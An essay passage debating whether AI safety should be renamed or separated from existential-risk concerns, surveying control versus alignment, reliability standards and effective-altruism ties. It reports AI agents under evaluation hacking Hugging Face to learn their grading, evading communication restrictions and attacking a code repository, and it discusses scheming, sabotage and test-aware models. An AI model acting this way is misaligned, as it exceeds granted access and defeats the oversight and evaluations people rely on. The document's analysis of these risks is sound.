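Some people who worry about existential risk wanted the word "security" before any government did. In a 2022 forum discussion, one participant pointed out that companies such as YouTube already used "safety", as in "trust and safety", for their work on pornography and racism, and that newcomers were confusing this work with research on dangerous AI. Another suggested "security" because it had more prestige than "safety", "ethics" or "responsibility", and because the methods of security research were probably more useful against existential risk. People trained in security expect someone to look for the weakest point in whatever they build, a habit that is useful when working with a model that might search for weaknesses itself.

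A third participant replied by comparing AI to a boat. Boat security keeps thieves from stealing the boat, and boat safety keeps passengers from falling off. Alignment seemed closer to safety, because developers are trying to build a machine that doesn't hurt anyone, and by the time they face a superintelligent adversary it may be too late for security to help. The participant who answered said that advanced AI comes with an adversary built in. They wrote that "the boat is thinking!", so a wet deck or a rough sea doesn't explain the danger.

 

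The boat analogy fits most of the failures in the table, and the thinking-boat analogy fits the last one. "Security" would suit a field that dealt only with models that deceive their owners and people who attack models. It would mislead as a name for everything in the table, because people who hear it will probably think of thieves, who have nothing to do with the hiring model or the chatbot that encourages delusions.

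### What "control" has meant

In the older usage, "control" included alignment. The control problem was how to cope with an AI system whose preferences differ from those of the people running it. One solution was alignment, which meant making sure the preferences never diverged. Another was locking the system in a secure computer.

The newer usage pairs alignment with control, which is the fallback if alignment fails. CeSIA's examples of control are monitoring, physical or virtual restrictions, and a shutdown switch. *Don't call it AI alignment* uses an intermediate definition, in which control covers any technical work that keeps people able to direct AI systems or restrict what they can do, whether or not anyone suspects the systems of bad aims.

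Engineers outside AI use "control" in a milder sense still. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes control in engineering as managing a system's behaviour to get a desired outcome despite disturbances, often with a feedback loop. A thermostat does this when it heats a cold room. The same section then calls for new techniques to control very powerful AI systems that may actively undermine the attempt. This is a big step from heating a room, where nothing deliberately resists control.

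This is why "control" sounds neutral even though its premise isn't. An official who reads "AI control" in a budget request may think of thermostats and off-switches, since nothing in the phrase suggests a model that tries to deceive its developers. Yet researchers who use the newer sense start by assuming such a model. They don't have to believe that any particular model is deceptive, just as a bank can audit its staff without thinking they are thieves. But a sceptic who finds the idea of an AI system with bad aims absurd has more reason to object to "control" than to "safety", and is less likely to notice the assumption behind it.

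### Is control worth the effort?

In the forum post *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, alignment researcher Mark Xu argues that control is neglected and much more tractable than alignment. Xu guessed that the post's readers should split about evenly between the two, and that an alignment researcher among them had roughly a 45% chance of doing more good by switching to control.

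He compared AI companies to a hedge fund that tries to stop employees from stealing its trading strategies. The fund could interview applicants carefully and make the office pleasant. If it did only that, and let everyone take the strategies home on a USB stick, its competitors would think it foolish. Alignment corresponds to the interviews, and control to a rule against taking the strategies home.

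Another advantage of control is that people have long worked on similar problems, such as protecting national secrets from insiders. Researchers can assume a model has a certain level of ability and bad intent, then test whether their precautions hold, without first settling what deception is or how likely it is. Established security professionals could judge any good proposal they produce. Xu thinks alignment proposals often rest on dubious assumptions about how minds and training work, and that no comparable profession exists to vouch for them. Perhaps the best argument for control as a separate technical field is that outsiders could check the work without accepting a theory about extinction.

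Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that better control makes untrustworthy AI systems more useful commercially, which would speed up the race to build them and make a pause harder. Dai also doubted that such systems could do much of the remaining work on alignment, since the hardest parts are philosophically confusing and people would struggle to check the answers. Companies would then use controlled AI systems to control more powerful ones, and the arrangement would become more fragile at each step. A defender of control replied that the research was unlikely to have much commercial value and that plenty of useful alignment work was easier to check, but conceded that control would probably start to fail once AI systems became even somewhat smarter than any human.

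Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, raises a different objection. He argues that control research deals only with deliberate scheming by the first AI systems powerful enough to transform research. He thinks these systems probably won't be what kills people, and that the superintelligent systems that follow are more dangerous. In the failure he considers most typical, a company asks its early AI how to align superintelligence, and the AI produces "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company believes the answer, builds the superintelligence and loses control of it. Because the early AI wasn't lying, even a perfect defence against scheming would have made no difference.

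Buck Shlegeris, one of control's main proponents, accepted much of this account of control's limits. He still thought that at least a fifth of all safety research should go toward stopping early AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research. He added that control also includes getting useful research out of a scheming AI. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement, which was over how likely early scheming was and how hard it would be to fix, but had not debated it.

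A reader of *The Case Against AI Control Research* illustrated Wentworth's argument with invented numbers, assuming a 10% risk from early AI followed by a 99% risk from superintelligence. The chance of surviving both is then 0.9%. Perfect control would eliminate the first risk but raise that chance to only 1%, while doubling the odds of surviving superintelligence would raise it to about 1.8%. The reader still concluded that both kinds of research deserved billions of dollars. If the risk from superintelligence is 20% instead, the chance of surviving both starts at 72%, and either improvement raises it to 80%. Much of the dispute about control is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is, and someone less pessimistic about that than Wentworth has little reason to share his low opinion of control.

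The complaint that control makes AI look safer than it is doesn't depend on those numbers. Kulveit (2025), in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, argues that a moderately serious accident might frighten governments into acting, and that control could prevent the accident without removing the underlying danger. The public would hear only that a company's safety systems had worked as designed. In the comments, Kulveit compared control to a dam that stops the floods that come every ten years but not the ones that come every fifty. Because people feel safe, they build houses by the river and lose more when the larger flood comes.

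One reply was that people already live by the river, and that it is wrong to leave them unprotected because others may later be careless. Another was that control can reveal harm nobody would otherwise notice, since many of the worst things a misaligned model could do inside a company, such as sabotaging research, would cause no visible accident. Kulveit answered that it matters who finds out. A company's safety team might catch its model misbehaving and the company might carry on regardless, whereas aviation became safer because crashes were public and states had to respond. The two sides are closer on this point than they sound, because if companies had to report what their monitoring caught, control would produce some of the warnings that Kulveit fears it would suppress.

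## The case for a separate technical field

None of the available names separates the technical work from existential risk, so people who want to separate them have to argue for it. Some base their case on the range of work that researchers already do. Others base it on how organisations adopt new machines, the methods of older engineering fields, or the reputation of the people who first worried about extinction. Several people who make these arguments take existential risk seriously themselves.

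### A field broader than extinction

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) claim that most research on making AI safe isn't about extinction. They see three problems with talking as if it were. Researchers who care about safety for other reasons may feel that the field isn't for them. The public may conclude that safety measures are only for extreme scenarios. People who doubt the predictions of extinction may also resist the safety measures. The paper concludes that researchers should treat existential risk as one concern among many, and should see AI safety as a continuation of the safety work that engineers have long done on aircraft, medicines and computer networks.

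Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's evidence is a literature review. On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic papers, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Papers also needed a word about some stage in a system's life, which nearly any machine-learning paper would have, since "model" and "data" both counted. The search produced 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. The researchers then discarded papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't include a clear need for safe algorithms in their stated motivation, or applied only to one narrow use. They sorted the remaining 383 into eight types of risk.

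| Type of risk, most papers first | Example of the research |
| --- | --- |
| Noise and outliers | Measuring how well models cope with corrupted inputs |
| Lack of monitoring | Finding out which concepts a neural network uses |
| System misspecification | Making a model forget some of its training data |
| Lack of control enforcement | Using human feedback to train language models to follow instructions |
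| Unsafe exploration | Testing whether agents can learn by trial and error without breaking safety limits |
| Adversarial attacks | Training models to resist inputs that attackers have altered |
| Changing conditions | Keeping a model accurate on data unlike its training data |
| Undesirable behaviour | Designing agents that let people correct them |

The papers that discuss existential risk directly are in the last and smallest group. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes papers on extinction as "a very small fraction" of the total, and says that about two-thirds of the 383 papers propose or test a way to reduce some risk.

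Many of these researchers probably wouldn't say they work on AI safety. The search didn't require that phrase, and the word "robust" was enough for a match. One large cluster of papers covers classifiers that stay accurate when some of their data is wrong, including older statistical methods such as random forests. A statistician might call that work robust statistics, and would have done it even if nobody had worried about AI. By Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, a paper could belong to the field without its author knowing, but some of these papers may be aimed only at accuracy, not at preventing harm.

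The small number for extinction has the opposite problem. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review left out online forums and most preprints, where many people who worry about extinction publish. The review also sorted papers by topic, which doesn't reliably show why researchers wrote them. The 11 papers that started the citation search include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses a cleaning robot as its example, and a proposal by Christiano and two colleagues for making AI systems debate each other. The review is therefore good evidence that a lot of safety research can be justified without the extinction argument, but weak evidence about how many researchers have that argument in mind.

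Someone who prefers the narrow usage could accept all this and still question whether anyone has been harmed. Researchers who study noisy data published more papers than any other group in the review, regardless of what others meant by "AI safety". Showing that talk of extinction keeps people out would require asking those who stayed away, because a count of published papers doesn't include them.

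Kasirzadeh argues more convincingly that legislators can write rules about failures inspectors can observe without first taking a position on superintelligence. A society may never agree on the odds of extinction, but it can agree that driverless cars should obey speed limits and that financial models should resist manipulation. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that today's fixes won't work on a superintelligent system by comparing them to early aircraft inspections, which grew into modern airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. The comparison holds only if people survive each failure and can learn from it, which those who fear extinction doubt.

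### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and they claim that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't mean trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

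Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable system is dangerous only if it has the power to act on the world, and that organisations grant this power in stages. They give the example of a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owner shuts it down, so it is never given important decisions. A more capable system might behave well until it had enough power to misbehave. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, because developers can look inside a model and can use AI to help detect it. They add that companies have a commercial reason to keep control, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable, and that regulators can act where this incentive is too weak.

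Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid either was or wasn't on course to hit, and further measurements settled the question. More observation is much less likely to settle the odds of a nuclear war.

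If this argument is right, researchers can work on control without taking a view on whether AI could cause human extinction. They can borrow the cybersecurity rule that each system gets only the access it needs, and the circuit breaker from safety engineering, which stops a process when it passes a limit.

The essay's prediction that AI will take decades to transform the economy matters little here. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but found Kapoor and Narayanan far too relaxed about its dangers. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. It had never depended on slow adoption, they wrote,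 since an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise. They admitted that government efforts to build resilience had been "underwhelming".

For AI systems that misbehave without a malicious user, the argument depends on three other premises: that organisations extend trust gradually, that the danger comes mainly from using AI rather than developing it, and that companies take basic precautions. The events of 2026 were strong evidence against the last two.

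*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes an evaluation in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Other OpenAI agents under evaluation used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, and some attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code to it. Extending trust gradually did not prevent the damage, because the agents did it during the tests that were supposed to show whether they should be trusted.

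Kapoor and Narayanan now say they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

The premise about gradual trust fits driverless cars well. Skorburg (2026) recounts in *Will AI Harm Us?* that Waymo spent more than a decade on its cars before opening a fully driverless service to the public, and began in sunny Phoenix suburbs with new roads laid out in a grid. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Companies have done nearly the opposite with language-model agents, releasing them while their reliability lags far behind their abilities. Skorburg thinks this unreliability protects people from an AI takeover for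 now. But unlike the safety of Waymo's cars, that protection weakens as the product improves.

Kapoor and Narayanan still defend much of their original position. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They also argue that the warning came early, when the agents were far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. I put less weight on the second point than they do.

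An early warning is of little use if a company doesn't share it with anyone outside. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites the attack on the RubyGems repository as an example of the risk of underreporting, since the attack happened in May and became public only after the Hugging Face incident.

The argument also covers less than it used to. In earlier remarks quoted by O'Reilly, Narayanan doubted that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would break the usual slow pattern. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity of that kind arrives. Narayanan wasn't very worried about the possibility, and argued that no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But many people who fear extinction expect the danger to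 come from such a discontinuity, so a framework that makes an exception for it doesn't answer them.

Kapoor and Narayanan's recommendations are also more demanding than before. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want investment in control research, usable tools, and organisational changes that get companies to adopt those tools. They expect extra money to do more good in control than in alignment. This may be a stronger case for separation than the original essay, because an official who dismisses extinction risk as absurd can now justify control research by pointing to a company that AI agents hacked.

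### The methods of other engineers

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI who later became its head of mission alignment, complained in 2021 that people worried about existential risk had rejected the safety practices of other engineering professions. Achiam, who identified with the worried group, called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" that otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022 Achiam said the field most needed to write a specification, hundreds of pages long, that set out for each area of use how an AI system should behave and how much error was acceptable. If ordinary methods like this are enough, the field mainly needs people who know how to apply them, whatever those people think about extinction.

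*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a 2026 forum post, is a belated reply from a physicist who now works on AI safety. The physicist once worked at a firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for a probe that flies through the sun's corona. These colleagues first established exactly what a part had to do, such as output a certain measurement every few milliseconds with noise within a stated limit. They then built a model that predicted the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its parts. Finally, they shook, spun, heated and irradiated the device, and compared the measurements with the predictions to find anything the model had missed.

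Suppose someone asks an advanced AI to found and run a company like Amazon. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody, including him, knew how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet. An AI that could invent such a business would be valuable because it could come up with ideas nobody has had, which is also why nobody could specify its work in advance.

The physicist still thinks the field will need these methods eventually. Engineers couldn't rehearse inside the sun, so the probe had to work the first time, as will the first AI systems with a real opportunity to take power. The specification would presumably have to describe an AI's motives rather than its actions, and nobody knows how to write such a specification. On this view, Achiam was right about the standard but blamed the wrong people, because the companies racing to build such systems, including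 OpenAI, are the ones failing to meet it.

Some readers of the post weren't convinced. One pointed out that AI companies already write huge specifications for their chatbots, covering topics from bioweapons to medical advice, and that these specifications grow as the models improve. Another suggested aiming for 99.99% reliability on narrow tasks. The physicist answered that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain.

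A third reader recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer. Engineers list the outcomes that must not happen and then the conditions that make them possible, without having to specify everything a system does. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, they have to prevent it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. The Hugging Face incident looks preventable by this method, because somebody could have listed "an agent under test can reach the internet" as such a condition. The physicist worries that a clever system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. That is a serious problem for an AI that is free to run a company, but less of one when the list restricts what the system can reach rather than how it behaves.

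Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes almost the opposite complaint to Achiam's, that the field has adopted safety engineering's terms but not its methods. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call this "safety revisionism". Their main example is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

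Before engineers can make a safety case, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should supply the numbers and leave the decision to society. Once the limit is set, engineers show that a system meets it. The strictest level of one common scale allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using a safety case to help set the target. Other proposals contain a promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining the term.

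They make a similar point about "red-teaming". In cybersecurity it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect and respond to it, while in AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay leaves out military AI, but it is the main concern for Khlaaf and Myers West. They fear that officials who recognise the vocabulary will approve systems that have only "a veneer of safety". They write that a Pentagon task force on generative AI tested what models could do instead of applying established military standards, and that its successor was set up for rapid experimentation. Meanwhile, the US Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

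Khlaaf and Myers West argue convincingly that the terms have changed meaning. It is harder to show that this change lowered the military's thresholds, because a defence department hurrying to stay ahead of China might have skipped its standards whatever terms were in use. They also treated worries about models acting autonomously as speculative, a view that is harder to defend after the incidents of 2026.

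The physicist's reply to Achiam applies to them too, since a general-purpose model has no single defined use on which to build a safety case. But they can answer that this is a reason to keep such models out of weapons. The physicist and Khlaaf may agree that current AI systems can't meet the standards of high-reliability engineering. The physicist wants researchers to find a way to meet those standards, while Khlaaf wants the military to apply them now.

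Khlaaf and Myers West don't support the turn to "security" either. They argue that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards will make national-security failures worse, because the threats and hazards interact. They also criticise the British institute for relying on the same kind of capability tests as the Pentagon. They think the field's focus on alignment has made "safety" easy to dismiss. When US Vice President JD Vance said that reliable power plants would help win the AI future and "hand-wringing about safety" would not, they noted that power plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering.

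### Distance from effective altruism

Safety research protects people only when engineers build it into real systems, and engineers may ignore a technique they associate with a philosophy they reject. Work on existential risk has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers, and to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Many effective altruists are drawn to longtermism, but most engineers subscribe to neither. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that the association has contributed to a "divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere" among researchers.

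Some people sympathetic to effective altruism also favor a separate technical field. One way to recruit an engineer is to say that machine-learning systems are becoming very powerful and somebody should make sure they do what people want. Another is to start with the most cost-effective ways to help poor people or animals, argue that the far future matters more, and arrive at AI as one of the most credible threats to it. An engineer can reject any step of the second pitch and still accept the first. People who make this argument don't necessarily want a complete break from the movement, and may be happy for its donors to keep funding research.

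The main reply is that the movement has been good at finding talented recruits, and the field depends on them. A separate AI safety community would also probably develop a group identity of its own before long. Another danger is that safety could become separate from machine learning as a whole, rather than just from the movement. It could then end up like cybersecurity at its worst, where specialists patch the most obvious holes after others have built something dangerous.

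It is unclear how much the association with existential risk matters in practice. It didn't stop companies from adopting alignment methods after GPT-3, when those methods helped sell the product. Reputation probably matters more for techniques that cost money or delay a release, since engineers need another reason to adopt them.

The argument may also be out of date. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces a wave of alarm in September 2026 to staff at AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. An engineer can now hear about extinction from colleagues without meeting an effective altruist. Franzen wasn't persuaded, and worries more about people using AI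 to oppress and kill other people. This disagreement is about the prediction itself, so hearing it from someone else wouldn't settle it.

### Which separation the arguments support

The argument from breadth supports separation by reason, because people can use it to justify safety research without mentioning extinction. It doesn't support a new name or a narrower scope. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want to keep the name "AI safety" and have it cover other risks as well as existential risk.

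Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also supports separating the field by reason and, to some extent, by scope, because they would put additional effort into control and defences against specific dangers before putting more into alignment.

Achiam criticizes the field's methods, and someone who fears extinction could accept all of that criticism and still keep the field's name, scope and reasons. At most, it implies that people could do the work without sharing that fear. Khlaaf and Myers West want to change both the scope and the reasons, with less attention to speculative abilities and more to military systems, but they want to keep the word "safety" and restore its older engineering meaning.

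The argument for distancing the field from effective altruism supports changing the reasons researchers give in public, and perhaps the field's name if it has become too closely tied to the movement, but not the field's scope. None of these arguments justifies a government replacing "safety" with "security".

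## The case that the two cannot be separated

People who want to keep the technical field tied to existential risk mostly accept that an engineer can do useful safety work without fearing extinction. But they worry that if hardly anyone in the field had that fear, it would affect which problems researchers chose and when they considered the work finished.

### Shared problems

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano tried to keep people from associating the word "alignment" with the product. He worried that companies would use alignment methods to build extremely inoffensive models, and that frustrated users would then turn against alignment.

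Christiano answered by distinguishing the method from decisions about how to use it. A company that had solved alignment, in his narrow sense, could decide whether its model wrote sexual content or discussed current politics. Another company could decide differently, and legislators could restrict both. Christiano didn't want to take sides in those decisions as an alignment researcher, but he did want to stop developers from releasing systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

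Christiano wanted to detach alignment from companies' content policies while keeping the extinction argument, which is a different separation from the one that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh or Narayanan and Kapoor defend. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20% and called it his most important reason for doing the work. He also wanted to keep working on current models. ChatGPT often made up facts and defended them when a user objected, and he thought training models to be honest now might help later, when people can no longer check what a model tells them.

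Some readers took him to mean that alignment had little to do with present-day AI. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, stressed the connection in "a reply but not an objection". Engineers can't make self-driving cars safe without systems that detect conditions unlike their training, or make recommendation feeds good for people without distinguishing what users want from what they seem to want. Rules for discriminatory software or AI weapons give governments legal precedents they could build on for more dangerous systems. Casper also thought these harms mattered in their own right, and that the field was losing potential allies. Several sympathetic outsiders had told him they felt dismissed by people who worried about existential risk.

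The first commenter on Casper's post disputed the point about allies. If researchers mainly need to influence the engineers who build AI, and those engineers regard most near-term safety advocates as "annoying scolds", then researchers may do better to keep their distance from those advocates. Casper had seen virtually no downside to being more popular, but becoming popular with one group can make a researcher less popular with another. Neither side offered evidence beyond conversations and impressions.

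Casper's argument about technical overlap is stronger, but overlap alone doesn't make separation impossible. It does make separation by scope harder, because cutting the "existential" projects would also cut useful ordinary ones, though it would take a project-by-project test to show how many. But overlap also makes it easier to separate the work from the reasons for doing it. If a car maker and someone who fears extinction both need a detector for unfamiliar conditions, the car maker can pay for it without being concerned about extinction. Opponents of this kind of separation have to show that the two would want different things from the same detector.

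### What counts as success

They might disagree about how reliable the detector has to be. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer in one conversation out of every 10,000. If it has a million conversations a day, it makes about 100 serious errors a day. Users complain about some of them, the developer fixes what it can, and the company may reasonably decide to keep selling the product. Now suppose another AI system has the same failure rate but makes 1,000 decisions a year in which a single failure would be irreversible. If failures are independent, its chance of avoiding failure for a year is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. Over ten years, the chance falls to about 37%. To keep the ten-year risk below 1%, developers would have to reduce the failure rate to about one in a million, a hundred times lower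 than the chatbot's.

They would also have to run far more tests. As a rule of thumb, to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and for one in a million they need about three million. Even then, the result holds only if the system behaves in use as it did in tests, and a model that recognises tests and changes its behaviour does not.

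Reliability figures can also mislead when a system is more capable than its overseers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train models on people's preferences, works only as long as people can recognise a bad answer. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and its developers eliminate every error that reviewers spot. If reviewers spot 95 errors on easy questions but only 20 on questions beyond their ability, five errors remain in the first case and 80 in the second. In both cases the reviewers now see no errors. A team whose product mostly gets easy questions could sensibly stop there, but a team worried about future systems would be stopping too early and couldn't tell from its own measurements.

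Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe "sandwiching", one way researchers have tried to study this problem in advance. It tests oversight methods on a model that knows more about a subject than its supervisor but less than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good answers out of the model, perhaps by watching it defend its answer in a debate against a copy of itself, and the expert then grades the result. A company that has the expert could ask the expert to supervise instead, so the experiment is most valuable as practice for subjects in which no expert exists.

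One reply is that engineers don't need to believe in extinction to want very low failure rates. They already set stricter limits for a reactor than for a toaster. Experts are also expensive, so companies have a commercial reason to find out how well cheaper supervisors can do. These reasons justify much of the technical work, but a company can lose no more than it owns, however many other people it harms. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore set standards too low for the worst accidents, unless a regulator who takes those accidents seriously requires higher ones.

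Another reply is that methods developed for today's products may carry over better than critics expect. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about extinction from superintelligent AI, points out that models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also learned to follow them in other languages and in programming. Early AI systems with roughly human abilities might therefore keep following instructions after people give them more power. Developers could then run many copies at high speed to solve the remaining alignment problems.

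The evidence for this is encouraging, but it comes from tasks that people can check, such as following instructions in French. In the plan's second step, somebody directs the AI systems to work on problems that current products don't have. A field that had never worried about those problems might not think to assign them.

### The danger that technical success leaves

Meeting the higher standard might still not make people safe. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would give to whoever or whatever controls it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult who wants an AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. An aligned AI might refuse, but somebody else could build one that doesn't, or retrain an existing one to comply. The biologist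 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of additional training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

Nielsen thinks an AI's refusals will always be easier to remove than to maintain, because people want AI that finds true answers and the same knowledge can cure diseases or cause them. If there is a cheap technology that could end humanity, which he calls a "recipe for ruin", powerful AI would help people discover it sooner. The outcome could then be terrible even if every AI obeyed its owner. He compares this to fire, because inventing a safe match is not enough to make society safe from fire. Americans spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires.

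Nielsen also argues that alignment work can increase the danger. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and its success started a race to build more powerful systems. He calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for much of it to sell their products. They have much less reason to pay for good institutions or for defences against engineered viruses. His test for a researcher's work is whether it makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society.

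Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, had defended it against a similar charge in January 2023. He argued that other people would have developed it anyway, that cruder methods worked nearly as well, and that researchers couldn't productively study the harder failures until someone had tried the simple fix. He made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A commenter disagreed and guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, mostly thanks to RLHF. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact mainly to its conversational format, its easy access, and a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, rejected the claim that speeding up AI matters little if others would soon do the same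 work, arguing that the downsides are larger than they appear.

Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2022 without RLHF, so the dispute over its effect may never be settled. But Nielsen's argument doesn't depend entirely on that dispute, because even if RLHF made little difference, he could still be right that an additional researcher would do more good outside the companies.

The alignment researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligent system comes to dominate the world, its values matter more than anything else, so alignment is the goal. Nielsen answered that alignment is still only part of making superintelligence safe, and a part that companies will probably supply. He admitted that alignment work might make such domination less likely while making it happen sooner, and called the issue "genuinely very complicated".

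In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (March 2025), Casper reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argued that alignment is sufficient for safety only if no catastrophe results from the combined effects of many systems and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compared AI to nuclear technology. Power stations and bombs reliably do what their operators want, so the technical problem is nearly solved, yet people remain in danger of nuclear war. Casper concluded that the priorities should be governments that understand AI, companies that have to disclose what they do, and better preparation for disasters, and that this work would never be finished.

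One commenter replied that alignment can be necessary without being sufficient. The commenter argued that if some laboratories study dangerous viruses without the strictest precautions, inventing those precautions wasn't necessarily a waste of time. In the commenter's view, some people should make the precautions cheap and easy to use, while others persuade laboratories to adopt them or argue against the research altogether. Casper agreed that the precautions were worth having, but thought it more likely than not that alignment was already good enough for safety. The commenter said this was a separate claim that deserved its own post.

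Another commenter doubted that the task would last forever. The commenter argued that systems much smarter than people would transform institutions within a few decades, and that people alive today would have little influence over the outcome after that. On this view, the technical work done before then matters enormously. Casper suspected that the argument relied on ordinary institutions losing control to a small regime, which he thought unlikely. The commenter denied that it did and said that smarter systems could be better at solving coordination problems.

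The 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face complicates both sides' arguments. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, so it is hard to maintain that alignment was already good enough. But if known control methods would have prevented the attack, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, the incident also fits Casper's expectation that disasters will usually involve people who didn't follow the best available practice.

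Nielsen and Casper make a strong case that a technical field can't remove existential risk by itself, but their case against separating the field from that risk is weaker. Many of the people Nielsen criticises believe in existential risk but still did work that he thinks increases it. A reader could conclude that alignment should become ordinary product engineering, with companies paying for it, so that people worried about extinction can concentrate on governance. But engineers who never think about extinction would then have no particular reason to ask whether a successful method makes extinction more likely.

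### Candour about motives

Even if a separate technical field did everything its supporters hope, some of its members would have joined because they feared extinction. They would have to decide what to tell hospital managers and ministers who asked why they did the work. If they hid their main reason and it came out, people might stop trusting them about everything else.

Something like this has happened with effective altruism. The movement's reputation suffered when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, because FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor and a proud effective altruist. Many people who had used the label began to call themselves "EA adjacent". In 2025 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told an interviewer that she was no expert on effective altruism and had the impression that the term was a bit outdated. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, is one of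 the movement's best-known figures, and Fortune (2025) had reported that he had joined Anthropic to help with its safety strategy.

Matt Reardon, who writes about effective altruism, responded that such evasions are "massively counterproductive" because people who ask about the connection usually know about it already, so a vague answer makes something harmless look like a guilty secret. He suggested replies that still kept some distance, such as saying that one sympathises with the movement's core ideas but sees one's work at Anthropic as distinct from them. He thought prominent effective altruists had overreacted to the FTX scandal, in which most outsiders barely noticed the movement. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, announced that he still identified as an effective altruist, "not EA adjacent".

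But Reardon doesn't think anyone has to advertise their beliefs. He considers it fine to stop using the label and to discuss AI safety "in secular terms". He objects to denials when someone asks directly. A denial can be sincere, since people change their minds. Commenters pointed out that Anthropic staff may disagree with many effective altruists about whether anyone should be building such powerful AI. Amodei later gave a more careful answer, comparing herself to someone who shares some of a political ideology without belonging to a party.

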